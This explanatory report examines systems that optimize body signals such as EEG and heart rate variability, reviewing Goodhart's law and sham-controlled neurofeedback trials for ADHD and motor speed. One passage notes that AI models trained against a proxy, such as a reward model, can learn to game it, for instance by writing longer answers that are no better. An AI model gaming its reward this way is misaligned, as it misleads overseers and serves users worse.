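# What happens when AI systems optimize users' measured physiological states

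## How a system steers a person by a body signal

In biofeedback, a person sees or hears a live measurement of their own body and learns to change it. Neurofeedback is biofeedback that measures brain activity. *Successful single-session neural self-regulation through neurofeedback varies between features* (Syrjänen, Silva and Astrand, 2026) traces neurofeedback to the 1950s, when Joe Kamiya found that people could deliberately alter one of their brain rhythms. Researchers have since tried it as a treatment for conditions from stroke to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and companies sell versions for the home. In some newer systems, the software also chooses what the person hears or sees to push the measurement in a wanted direction.

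The Muse headband, a consumer device for meditation, runs the basic loop. Sensors on the forehead and behind the ears pick up the brain's electrical activity and send the signal to a phone. After a short calibration exercise to set the wearer's baseline, the app classifies the signal as "active", "neutral" or "calm". The company keeps its formula private, but Treves, Bajwa and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation*, think it probably rewards two brain rhythms, alpha and theta.

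The wearer hears the result as weather sounds. *Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment* (van der Schoot, Wilpert and van Horn, 2024) describes a rainforest setting in which an active state brings storm and hard rain, a neutral state brings wind and soft rain, and a calm state brings dripping water and birdsong. More time in the calm state earns more points and birds, according to Muse's *A Personal Meditation Coach in the Palm of Your Hand*. The wearer tries focusing on the breath or letting a thought go, and keeps doing whatever brings birdsong.

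Syrjänen and colleagues published the workings of their laboratory system. Ten times a second, a computer took the latest quarter-second of brain activity, filtered out eye movements, calculated the strength of one rhythm and compared it with a threshold based on the person's early attempts. An arrowhead on the screen pointed up when the rhythm's strength was on the desired side of the threshold. The researchers told participants to control the arrow mentally, without using their muscles, but suggested no strategy. The usual explanation of how people manage this is reinforcement, in which brain activity that comes just before a reward becomes more likely to recur.

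The reward is also a stimulus, and it can work against its purpose. Maya Ackerman, a computer engineering professor, bought a Muse and found it very hard to reach the birdsong. Santa Clara University's *getting to the birds* reports that the device gave her what she calls "biofeedback anxiety".

### What the signals measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the weak electrical activity of millions of neurons firing together. A computer splits the recording into frequency ranges, called bands, and calculates the power in each. The most relevant bands here are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30), though laboratories draw the boundaries slightly differently.

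No EEG band measures a single mental state. According to *Normal EEG Waveforms*, a StatPearls clinical reference page, theta appears with drowsiness, and strong emotion can also raise it in children and young adults. Alpha is strongest when a person relaxes with closed eyes, and it weakens with open eyes or mental effort. Beta often increases during drowsiness and under most sedatives. *The effect of alertness and attention* reports that alpha power at the back of the head was about twice as high in a "snooze" condition as in a neutral one, so a device that rewards alpha may reward dozing.

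EEG recordings also contain artefacts, which are signals from sources other than the brain. *Physiological artifacts in scalp EEG and ear-EEG* documents sideways eye movements that altered theta and alpha readings at the front of the head, where the headband has two of its sensors. Research laboratories try to control for artefacts and other influences on the readings. In *Chronic pain as a brain imbalance between pain input and pain suppression*, participants avoided caffeine for an hour and alcohol for a day before the recordings. The researchers watched for drowsiness, which can raise theta, and removed artefacts caused by blinking and teeth clenching. A person meditating at home has only the app's automatic correction.

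Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. *Heart rate variability over the decades* (Sundas, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gaps between beats may vary by 10% to 30% even at a steady pulse. The sympathetic branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up under stress, and the parasympathetic branch slows it down at rest. HRV mainly reflects the parasympathetic branch, so people read a high value as a sign of relaxation or recovery. Clinics measure HRV from the heart's electrical activity, while watches shine light into the skin and time the pulse of blood.

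HRV changes for many reasons that have little to do with peace of mind. In *Development of autonomic heart rate modulations during childhood and adolescence*, young people's HRV fell when they sat or stood up from lying down. Drinking alcohol lowers HRV for a while. Illness and the phase of the menstrual cycle also affect it, according to *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*.

A stress score is a number that a wearable computes from heart rate, heart rate variability and other signals and presents as the user's stress. Anything that changes these signals can change the score, regardless of how the wearer feels. *The Impact of Alcohol on Sleep Physiology* found that low-to-moderate drinking raised night-time heart rate by about 3 beats a minute, so drinking at an enjoyable dinner could plausibly raise the score.

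### Who does the optimizing

A system can use a body signal in three arrangements, which differ in what learns or chooses.

In **user training**, the person learns to change the signal, as with the headband and the arrowhead. The software sets the target and keeps score, and the wearer's brain does the optimizing.

In **stimulus selection**, software chooses sounds, lights or other stimuli that change the signal. The person doesn't have to try to change it, or even be awake. Muse, for example, also sells a night-time feature that plays audio aimed at a particular stage of sleep. The software does the optimizing, or the engineers do if the software only follows a rule they wrote. Some systems learn from each person's responses which stimulus to play next.

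**Model training** adjusts an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the output scores better on the signal. The optimizing happens during training, but its results reach everyone who uses the finished model, including people who never wore a sensor. If a company trained a chatbot to raise its users' HRV, replies that tended to precede a rise would become more common, whatever the reason for the rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with a different signal, an automatic estimate of an answer's quality. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained against the estimate may learn to write longer answers that are no better.

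The difference matters when the signal can change without the wearer becoming calmer. A wearer who gets birdsong by shutting their eyes can notice that they feel no calmer, but software that receives only the signal cannot distinguish this from real calm. It can also try far more options in an evening than a person can.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The target outcome is what the person wants from the system, such as fewer symptoms, better sleep or a better life. The system optimizes a proxy for that outcome. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known version of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

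Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in body signals:

- **Noise.** Picking the highest readings also picks the luckiest errors, so a wearer's best session was probably not quite as good as its score.
- **Extremes.** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail outside it. Moderately high alpha may go with calm, while very high alpha may mean that the wearer is nodding off.
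- **Causes.** An action can change the measure and leave the goal alone. Manheim and Garrabrant give the case of a teacher who alters the grades. Closing one's eyes to raise alpha is similar.
- **Other people's goals.** Someone may have their own reasons to raise the number, such as an employee whose employer looks at the stress scores.

In this report, proxy gaming means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the target outcome, whether or not anyone intends it.

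Some proxies remain useful despite Goodhart's law. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between the two, and study what happens to G as M is pushed higher. If G and ξ are independent, both follow bell curves, and G has three times the variance of ξ, then G accounts for three quarters of any high reading on average. Among the very highest readings, M becomes a weaker guide to which has the higher G, but G itself keeps rising on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

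They also construct a case where optimization does harm, because the discrepancy between M and G is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest when G is low. Selecting for a high M then selects almost entirely for a large discrepancy, and G falls to its minimum. Which case a given body signal resembles is an empirical question, but an EEG score that a tense jaw can inflate looks like the harmful one.

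### The chain that has to hold

For a benefit to come through the signal, three links must hold:

1. The feedback or stimulus changes the signal.
2. The change in the signal produces a change in the body or mind.
3. That change improves the target outcome.

People often fail to learn to control a body signal through feedback, and success also depends on the signal. *Control Freaks* (Sorger, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2019), a review of control conditions for neurofeedback with brain scanners, cites an estimate that about 30% of participants never learn to control the signal. In a study by Syrjänen and colleagues, all twenty participants controlled at least two of the four brain rhythms they tried, but none could raise theta at the front of the head.

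The second link, from the measured signal to the person's experience, is harder to check. In *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?*, Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard (2022) point out that a person who learns to change one kind of brain activity may do it by changing other activity upstream, which may be what alters the experience. They discuss an experiment in which people learned to reduce activity in a brain region linked to pain. Those who reduced it more also felt less pain, but a different region could have driven both changes. Kvamme and colleagues concede that a patient has no reason to care about this as long as the relief is reliable. It matters to a designer because software that finds another way to lower the measured activity may leave the upstream cause, and therefore the pain, unchanged.

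The third link can fail even when the first two hold, because a person who is calmer for ten minutes a day may not be less anxious over the month.

People may benefit from feedback on a body signal even if they don't learn to change the signal. Treves and colleagues pooled sixteen randomized trials, with 763 participants, of consumer headbands that give feedback on brain activity. They also included five experiments that compared the same people with and without feedback. Most of the trials used a meditation app as the comparison. Psychological distress fell slightly more with the headbands. The pooled data gave no evidence that users had changed the brain signal, but only four of the sixteen trials measured it. Treves and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit is "neurosuggestion", a placebo effect of brain technology.

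The headband's score does carry some information about attention. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation* includes a study in which the state that Muse labels as mind wandering was associated with mistakes in counting breaths. But even when a signal tracks attention reasonably well, feedback on it can fail to teach the wearer anything extra.

### How a trial isolates the signal

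People often start a treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved without it. Expectation, practice and a friendly therapist help too. Researchers call these influences nonspecific effects because they do not depend on the trained signal.

To separate them, a trial gives one group sham feedback, which looks real but does not depend on the signal being trained. A computer may generate the sham, or it may be a recording of another participant's feedback, which is called a yoked control. If Ben is yoked to Anna, he hears the rain and birdsong that her brain activity produced. He hears birdsong as often as she did, but its timing does not depend on his own brain activity.

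The comparison also needs blinding, meaning that neither the participants nor the people who rate their symptoms know who is in which group. Blinding can fail if Ben gets sham feedback and notices that the weather does not respond to him. Syrjänen and colleagues warn that sham feedback can also reduce motivation, which would make the real training look better than it is. But Sorger and colleagues note that most placebo treatments contain something active. With sham feedback, Ben still sits quietly and practises paying attention, which may help him and make the real training look less effective.

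Another design avoids some of these problems by training two groups in opposite directions. In an experiment that Sorger and colleagues describe, one group learned to produce a brain pattern associated with liking a face, and another learned to produce a pattern associated with disliking one. Faces that had seemed neutral became more attractive to the first group and less attractive to the second. A general belief in the treatment is unlikely to explain these opposite results.

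Researchers report trial results as effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Treves and colleagues found that headbands had an advantage of 0.16 in reducing distress.

Suppose two groups both start with an average score of 60 on a symptom questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points. After three months, the group given real feedback and the group given sham feedback both average 45. Each group has improved by 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, and a company that tested only the real-feedback group could advertise a very large effect. But the specific effect, the part that depends on the signal, is the difference between the two improvements, which is zero. With only twenty people in each group, chance alone could shift that difference by about 0.6 standard deviations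 in either direction, so a zero from a small trial is weak evidence that the signal has no effect. The equal gains from real and sham training in ADHD are stronger evidence because they come from a large trial.

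## ADHD: real and sham brain training produced equal gains

Children with ADHD have unusual difficulty sustaining attention, sitting still or both. Stimulant drugs such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) reduce the symptoms, at least in the short term, but they can have side effects, and some families want an alternative. One is neurofeedback, which about one in ten American children with ADHD had received by 2016, according to a survey cited in *For Which Children with ADHD is TBR Neurofeedback Effective?* (Roley-Roberts, Pan and colleagues, 2022).

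### Why lower the theta/beta ratio?

Brain recordings of children with ADHD often show a lot of theta, the slow activity that also appears with drowsiness, and little of the faster beta. Clinicians reasoned that a child who learned to lower the ratio of theta power to beta power, known as the theta/beta ratio, would pay better attention. *Pediatric Integrative Medicine Approaches to Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a review, traces the approach to 1976, when Joel Lubar and a colleague reported improvement in a hyperactive child after training a rhythm of 12 to 14 hertz. Lubar later developed protocols that rewarded beta and discouraged theta. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the use of the ratio in diagnosing ADHD.

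A link between a high ratio and ADHD does not show that lowering the ratio will help. An inattentive child may get bored and drowsy during the recording, in which case the high ratio is a result of the inattention. Most children with ADHD may not have a high ratio anyway. According to the same review, about 26% do, compared with 2.5% of healthy children.

Schummer and Sguigna (2024), who both used to work at a Californian clinic for attention disorders, describe the usual procedure in a critical review of a trial with results unfavourable to the treatment. As with the Muse headband, it starts with a short calibration, which takes about three minutes. Whenever the child's brain activity then shifts towards the pattern that clinicians associate with attention, the child sees and hears a reward within a quarter of a second. A technician sits with the child, watches the recording and keeps the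 child engaged. Schummer and Sguigna recommend at least three sessions a week.

### A sham that reacted to blinks

By the early 2010s, several randomized trials had found that neurofeedback helped children with ADHD, but the children and their parents knew who was getting it. A team led by the psychiatrist L. Eugene Arnold noted in its grant application, listed on the database Grantome, that three of four small blinded trials had found no advantage over sham feedback. The team considered the neurofeedback in those trials poor, so it was still unclear whether good neurofeedback would work better than sham.

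It is hard to argue that sceptics set the treatment up to fail, because several members of the team, the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group, had built their careers on it. Lubar, Vincent Monastra and Laurence Hirshberg all helped to conceive and design the trial. Monastra directed a clinic for attention disorders and had co-developed a commercial ADHD assessment, and Hirshberg owned a centre that sold neurofeedback. Monastra also trained the technicians, spoke to them by phone every week and reviewed 287 videotaped sessions.

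*Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Arnold, Arns and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that recruited 144 children aged 7 to 10 with moderate or severe ADHD. Each child had a theta/beta ratio of at least 4.5, roughly 1.2 standard deviations above the norm for their age, so the trial tested the training on the children it should suit best. Two children dropped out early, which left 84 with real feedback and 58 with sham.

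The children were scheduled for 38 sessions, about three a week. After 19 sessions, any child whose ratings had not improved by at least 10% stopped training. Twenty-eight children stopped at that point, but the team kept assessing them and included them in the results. Another 104 completed all their sessions.

The sham had to fool the technicians as well as the children. A technician could see both the child and the brain recording, and would soon notice if the child blinked and the trace did not move. The team therefore played each sham child a recording of another child's brain activity, with the artefacts from the sham child's own blinks and fidgeting added to it. The rewards depended on the other child's theta and beta activity. An investigator at another location programmed the treatments over the internet, so nobody at the two sites needed to know which treatment each child was getting.

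Schummer and Sguigna object that no such trial can be truly blind, because a competent technician will check whether the child's movements show up in the trace. But the superimposed artefacts were meant to defeat that check, and they seem to have worked. When the team later asked people to guess, only about a quarter correctly identified the sham.

The main outcome was parent- and teacher-rated inattention, which improved by about 1.5 standard deviations with both real and sham feedback. The groups differed by 0.01 at the end of treatment. On a separate rating of overall improvement, 61% of the real group and 54% of the sham group counted as responders, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

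An engineer who had seen only the records of the 84 children given real feedback might have built software to lower the ratio faster, and so put all the effort into the one part of the treatment that made no measurable difference.

With groups of 84 and 58, chance could shift the difference between them by about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. The trial therefore rules out a large specific effect at the end of treatment, but not a small one.

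### The months after training

Defenders of neurofeedback often say its benefits keep growing after the sessions stop, as they might if the brain had learned a skill. *Sustained effects of neurofeedback in ADHD*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others), found that the improvement in inattention was medium-sized just after training and large some months later.

Something like this seemed to be starting in the Collaborative Group's trial. Thirteen months after enrolling, the children who had received real feedback had improved slightly further, while those who had received the sham had slipped back slightly. The difference between the groups was now 0.23, but chance could still easily explain it. If the treatments were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 41% of the time (p = .412).

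*Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2022) reports a follow-up of 120 of the children at 25 months. Parents' ratings of inattention had improved by 1.63 standard deviations with real feedback and 1.42 with sham, which was not a significant difference. Responders were now more common in the sham group (66%) than in the real-feedback group (58.6%). The team attributed most of the improvement to nonspecific effects.

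The best evidence for a real effect comes from medication use. At 13 months, children who had received real feedback were using significantly less medication than the sham group (p = .012). Schummer and Sguigna add that 40% of the real-feedback group were in remission, compared with 19% of the sham group, and argue that the trial's main outcome was too crude to detect the change. At 25 months, 38.6% of the real-feedback group needed medication, compared with 57.1% of the sham group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .059).

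The lower medication use is not easy to dismiss, because families still did not know which treatment their child had received, so faith in neurofeedback is an unlikely explanation. But medication was a secondary outcome, and testing many outcomes can produce an occasional significant difference by chance. The children were also off medication during the 25-month assessments, so the sham group's greater medication use was not hiding worse symptoms. If real feedback had left children with better attention, these ratings should have shown it. A new trial with medication use as its prespecified main outcome could settle the matter.

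The average effect could also be zero because some children gain and others lose. Roley-Roberts and colleagues, who worked on the trial, tested whether the effect differed for children with other diagnoses. Children with an anxiety disorder did worse with real feedback than with sham, by 0.79 standard deviations. Children with oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of angry and defiant behaviour, did no better with real feedback at the end of treatment but were 0.74 standard deviations ahead at 13 months, mainly because the sham group had relapsed.

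Only eight children with anxiety alone and twelve with oppositional defiant disorder alone had received the sham, so it is unclear whether either difference is real, though both would matter a great deal if they were. Roley-Roberts and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it included too few children, but they still advise against this training for anxious children. When they excluded the anxious children, the advantage of real feedback among the rest was 0.21 at the end of treatment, which could also be due to chance.

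### Raters who knew and raters who didn't

The European ADHD Guidelines Group, a network of researchers, pooled the randomized trials of neurofeedback in 2013, 2016 and 2025. Each time, it compared probably blinded ratings with ratings from the people closest to the treatment, such as parents who helped with training at home. These people usually knew who was getting neurofeedback. A teacher could count as probably blinded if the training took place at a clinic, and so could a parent in a trial with a convincing sham.

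*Neurofeedback for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Cortese, Ferrin and colleagues, 2016) pooled 13 trials with 520 children and adolescents. The least blinded raters reported a benefit of 0.35 standard deviations in total symptoms, but the benefit was no longer significant when the ratings were probably blinded. *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 38 trials with 2,472 participants and found the same gap between the two kinds of ratings.

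| Analysis | Benefit according to the least blinded raters | Benefit according to probably blinded raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (total symptoms only) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Cortese and colleagues, 2016 | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

*Effect sizes in standard deviations. The ranges cover total symptoms, inattention and hyperactivity.*

The main estimate in the 2025 analysis pools the 20 trials, with 1,207 participants, that had probably blinded ratings of total symptoms. The benefit was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.18. Even the top of that range falls short of a small effect. One trial with 142 children could not rule out a small average benefit, but the pooled trials nearly do.

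The gap in the table could reflect a real improvement that parents see at home but teachers don't see at school. *EEG neurofeedback treatments in children with ADHD* pooled five trials and found that teachers also reported less inattention after neurofeedback (0.30), though no significant change in hyperactivity.

The Collaborative Group's trial makes this explanation less likely, because parents in that trial were also blinded and reported very large improvements with both the real and the sham training. The simpler explanation is that people tend to see improvement when they know a child is getting a promising treatment. This expectation effect also appears in insomnia trials.

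Westwood and colleagues also looked at seven trials that compared neurofeedback directly with methylphenidate. The drug did better by 0.68 standard deviations. Methylphenidate beats a placebo by a similar margin, roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so this is about what we would expect if neurofeedback worked as well as a placebo. The ratings were not blinded, so parents who believe in drugs may have favoured methylphenidate.

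### Two exceptions

In the 2025 analysis, neurofeedback did show a small benefit in two places. The first was in trials that followed an established "standard" protocol. In nine such trials, with 681 participants, probably blinded raters reported a benefit of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.40). Critics of negative trials would predict this result, since they often complain that researchers used outdated or careless methods.

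Westwood and colleagues doubt that a benefit of this size matters to patients. It appeared for total symptoms but not for inattention or hyperactivity separately, which is odd if the children really were more attentive or less restless. The nine trials also mixed two methods, one that trains frequency bands and one that trains slower shifts in the brain's electrical activity. The estimate is also smaller than the 0.36 reported in 2016, when only three trials were available. Still, the result is in the direction the defenders would expect, and it gives them a specific prediction to test in larger trials.

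The other exception was processing speed, the speed at which people complete simple mental tasks. Across 15 comparisons, people who had received neurofeedback were faster by 0.35 standard deviations, and they had a similar advantage 6 to 12 months later. Hope for improvement is less likely to bias a timed test than a questionnaire. But the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.69, and the results varied a lot between trials. Six of the 15 estimates came from just three trials with overlapping comparison groups, so the analysis counted some people more than once.

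Expectation can also affect timed tests, since someone who believes the training worked may try harder. *Surface electroencephalographic neurofeedback improves sustained attention in ADHD* found a benefit of 0.32 on laboratory tests of sustained attention. In the studies that blinded their participants, the benefit was only 0.05.

### Did the children learn to lower the ratio?

Arnold and colleagues fitted a line to each child's ratios over the course of the training to see whether they rose or fell. The line sloped down in 67% of children with real feedback and 59% with sham feedback, a difference well within chance for groups of this size.

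Schummer and Sguigna say that the team misjudged what chance would produce. They put the reliability of the ratio measurements at 96% and argue that only 4% of children should therefore change by chance. This misreads the statistic, because high reliability means that children keep roughly the same ranking from one measurement to the next. Each child's ratio still varies a little, and a line fitted to random variation slopes downwards about half the time.

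The complaint about poor learning is still fair. If real feedback hardly lowered the theta/beta ratio more than sham feedback did, the trial cannot show what would happen to a child whose ratio fell a lot. It does show that 38 supervised sessions did not reliably teach children to lower the ratio, and that their symptoms improved by 1.5 standard deviations anyway. A special ability to control theta and beta is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

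Other trials changed the signal more successfully. In *Learning curves of theta/beta neurofeedback in children with ADHD*, children learned to change both theta and beta. How much they learned was not significantly related to how much their symptoms improved, and parents and teachers saw no advantage over the comparison group. After the training, these children had less theta than the comparison group while resting with their eyes open, but not during a task, when children with ADHD need the help.

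Westwood and colleagues repeated their analysis using only trials in which participants had demonstrably learned to change the signal, and got much the same result. Only five trials qualified, so this is suggestive at best. In a Hong Kong trial, *A double-blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper-alpha neurofeedback* (2026), Wang, Hui and colleagues responded to the problem by fitting the target to each child's own brain rhythm.

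According to the review *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD*, a high ratio at the start does not reliably predict who will respond. This is a further difficulty for the theory, because if a high ratio causes inattention, children with the highest ratios should have the most to gain from lowering it.

### Is sham feedback a treatment?

Schummer and Sguigna argue that the Collaborative Group compared neurofeedback with another treatment, not a placebo. They say the sham display gave children real feedback on muscle tension because it included their own muscle activity. They cite a study in which such feedback alone reduced ADHD symptoms. Staff also asked every child about food and sleep at each session and handed out a list of recommended breakfasts.

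The trial's designers also think the sham sessions probably helped. In their grant application, they anticipated an "obvious nonspecific benefit" from doing a focused activity several times a week with "a friendly, encouraging adult". After the trial, they wrote that the sham group's improvement had lasted too long to be only a placebo response.

The two groups received the same attention, practice and breakfast advice, and differed in whether the reward depended on the child's own theta and beta brain waves. If the sham was a good treatment, the equal results mean that basing the reward on those brain waves did not make it noticeably better. Schummer and Sguigna disagree, and conclude that nothing can be learned about neurofeedback from the trial.

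About four in ten children given real feedback, and nearly half of those given sham, did not count as responders, so there was plenty of room for further improvement. This counts against the stronger version of the objection, that the brain signal could add nothing because practising attention had already produced all the improvement possible.

A sham control can also harm the group that gets real feedback. *Neurofeedback in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, the plan for a German trial, notes that many children given real feedback in earlier trials believed they had the placebo. A child who believes the feedback is fake may stop trying. Schummer and Sguigna go further and doubt that anyone could create a valid sham, because sham-controlled trials keep finding that neurofeedback works no better than the sham. But if that result is taken as evidence that the sham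 is invalid, no sham-controlled trial could ever count against the treatment.

Researchers can avoid the dispute by comparing neurofeedback with a clearly different treatment. *An RCT into the effects of neurofeedback on neurocognitive functioning* compared theta/beta training with stimulant medication and physical exercise. Medication improved children's performance on cognitive tests more than neurofeedback did, and neurofeedback was no better than exercise. Westwood and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between neurofeedback and exercise or computerized cognitive training, though few trials had made the comparison.

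These results don't show how much the sessions helped, because the Collaborative Group's trial had no untreated children for comparison. Children could enter only if both parents and teachers rated their inattention at least 1.5 standard deviations above the norm. Some will have qualified while their symptoms were temporarily worse than usual and would have improved without the sessions.

Trials that include people without neurofeedback have had mixed results. In *A pilot meta-analysis on self-reported efficacy of neurofeedback for adolescents and adults*, people who had received neurofeedback rated their inattention 0.48 standard deviations lower than people on a waiting list or in usual care did, but participants knew whether they had been on the waiting list. Bink, Bongers and colleagues (2016) compared usual care with and without neurofeedback in *1-year follow-up of neurofeedback treatment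 in adolescents with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder*. A year later, both groups had improved equally.

A family paying for 38 sessions of brain training has reason to care which part of the treatment helped, even if their child is doing better, because a child can get encouragement from an adult and regular practice at paying attention without an EEG.

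## Two trials in which the trained brain signal did change

In two double-blind trials, people given real neurofeedback changed the trained brain signal clearly more than people given sham feedback. Defenders of neurofeedback can blame poor learning when real and sham feedback give equal results in ADHD, but that objection largely doesn't apply to these trials. In one, the symptoms of children with ADHD still improved no more with real feedback than with sham. In the other, healthy adults began to move sooner.

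### A target refitted to each child

Wang and colleagues suspected that children had learned poorly in earlier trials because everyone got the same target. Brain rhythms differ between people and drift from day to day, so training on a fixed frequency band can miss the activity it is meant to reward. The team trained the upper part of the alpha band, which researchers have linked to attention and memory. Healthy adults who trained it had done better on cognitive tests.

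The power in an EEG falls as frequency rises, and alpha shows up as a bump on that slope. Software fitted a curve to the slope and the bump in a resting recording, and took the top of the bump as the child's alpha peak. The band to raise ran from the peak to 2 hertz above it, and the band to lower ran from 6 hertz below the peak to 1 hertz below it. For a child with a peak at 9 hertz, the game would reward activity at 9 to 11 hertz and discourage activity at 3 to 8 hertz. The software repeated the fit before every session, so both bands moved if the peak had moved.

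The child then flew an aeroplane across a screen. The plane advanced only when upper-band power rose relative to lower-band power, and a higher ratio made it fly faster. Muscle activity in the face and neck moved it up and down. In the sham version, the child's muscles still controlled the height, but another child's recorded brain activity drove the plane forward. This partial control may have made the sham more convincing. 56% of caregivers and 60% of staff guessed the treatment correctly, which was not significantly better than chance.

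The analysis covered 48 children aged 6 to 12, who had eight sessions over four weeks. In an average training run of about ten minutes, the ratio rose by 26% with real feedback and 6% with sham. Wang and colleagues counted a child as a learner if the ratio was higher in the last session than in the first, as it was for 21 of the 26 children given real feedback (81%) and 8 of the 22 given sham (36%). About half of children would meet that definition by chance, so the size of the change is better evidence. Over the eight sessions, the ratio rose by 1.8 standard deviations more with real feedback than with sham.

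Parents rated symptoms on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 is average and higher is worse. The ratings fell by 0.44 points with real feedback and 0.42 with sham. The effect sizes were 0.88 and 1.26, and the sham figure is larger only because the children in that group changed by more similar amounts. The difference between the groups was 0.06 standard deviations (p = .88). Six months later there was still no significant difference, though only 34 families provided ratings.

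The trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.83 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues estimate that detecting a medium-sized difference would take about 64 children per group, but argue that the observed difference was too small for the result to be explained by low numbers alone. That argument is a little generous, because the confidence interval on the rating scale runs from about a quarter of a point in favour of real feedback to about a quarter of a point in favour of sham, and a quarter of a point is more than half of what either group gained. The pooled ADHD trials make an undetected benefit of that size less likely, although most earlier trials trained other signals.

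Real feedback did make children faster at two simple tasks. On a pegboard test with their non-preferred hand, they placed 1.5 more pegs than before, while the sham group placed 0.2 more. They also responded faster on a computerized attention test. The differences between the groups were large (effect sizes of 1.09 and 1.21) and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the children got no better at telling targets from distractors or avoiding mistaken responses, so they seem to have become quicker without becoming more attentive.

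Seven other measures from these tests showed no significant difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues want the gains in speed replicated before anyone relies on them. The gains fit the small advantage in processing speed that Westwood and colleagues found across ADHD trials.

### Fewer beta bursts, faster movements

Beta activity over the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles, comes in short bursts. People tend to react more slowly when more bursts occur just before they have to move. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* (He, Everest-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who learned to suppress the bursts would react faster.

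Twenty healthy adults aged 18 to 21 took part, ten with real feedback and ten with sham. On each trial, a basketball drifted across a screen for four seconds. Four times a second, a computer calculated the average beta power over the previous half-second and lowered the ball a step if the power was above a threshold. The threshold was the level that the person's beta power had exceeded a quarter of the time in a recording at rest. Participants tried to keep the ball up. The researchers told them that imagining a movement might help, but encouraged them to try other strategies too.

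The screen then went black for two or three seconds, until a cue signaled the participant to pinch a force meter as fast as possible. In comparison blocks, the same people watched the ball without trying to control it. Everyone trained on three days, using each hand in turn.

For the sham group, the ball followed recordings of other people at rest. An unresponsive ball would have been frustrating, so whenever participants tried to control it, the researchers made a drop 20% harder to trigger, which kept the ball higher. Participants didn't know there was a sham group, and the two groups reported similar effort, frustration and strategies.

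| Group | Reaction time while only watching the ball | Reaction time after controlling the ball | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | 349 ms | 319 ms | 30 ms |
| Sham feedback | 336 ms | 328 ms | 8 ms (not significant) |

The real group suppressed bursts more than the sham group did, and arm sensors showed no sign that they did so by moving. On individual trials, more time spent in bursts before the cue predicted a slower pinch. Larger reductions in bursts also went with larger gains in speed, unlike in *Learning curves of theta/beta neurofeedback in children with ADHD*, where learning and benefit were unrelated.

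Beta bursts predicted reaction time, but average beta power did not. A game based on average power, the more usual choice, might have trained people just as well, but on a less useful signal.

The result is less secure than its very small p-values suggest. He and colleagues treated the two sides of each person's brain as independent, which turned 20 people into 40 samples. They justified this by showing that success on one side did not significantly predict success on the other, but with ten people that test could easily miss a link. After controlling the ball, the real group was only 9 milliseconds faster than the sham group. The rest of its 22-millisecond advantage came from slower reactions while watching, which could be due to chance.

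A separate double-blind trial makes the finding more credible. In *Neurofeedback-induced desynchronization of sensorimotor rhythm elicits pre-movement downregulation of intracortical inhibition*, Muraoka, Iwama and Ushiba (2024) trained 22 young adults to suppress a related rhythm over the motor cortex, using a yoked sham control. After about 40 minutes of training, people given real feedback reacted about 10 milliseconds faster than before, but the sham group did not improve.

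Muraoka and colleagues also used magnetic pulses to measure inhibition in the motor cortex, which normally weakens just before a movement. After real training, the inhibition weakened more, and people with a larger change tended to gain more speed. Only some of the participants were measured, but the results suggest a plausible mechanism linking the trained signal to faster movement.

Other results are weaker. In the pilot study *Exploring the Feasibility of Bidirectional Control of Beta Oscillatory Power*, healthy adults controlled beta no better with real feedback than with sham feedback, although lower beta was associated with slightly faster reactions in the real condition. In *Cortical beta coherence provides a stronger non-invasive predictor of movement vigor*, Pierrieau, Dussard and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of changing beta on movement speed as modest and say that some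 studies found none.

### Why the beta target carried through

The most likely reason is that few steps separate the beta bursts from the hand's movement, since the motor cortex issues the command to pinch. In Khanna and Carmena's *Beta band oscillations in motor cortex reflect neural population signals* (2017), monkeys learned to raise and lower beta. Their other brain rhythms changed in different ways, which suggests that they used different strategies, but high beta delayed movement in every monkey. A target like this leaves less room for proxy gaming, because several ways of changing the signal also change the outcome.

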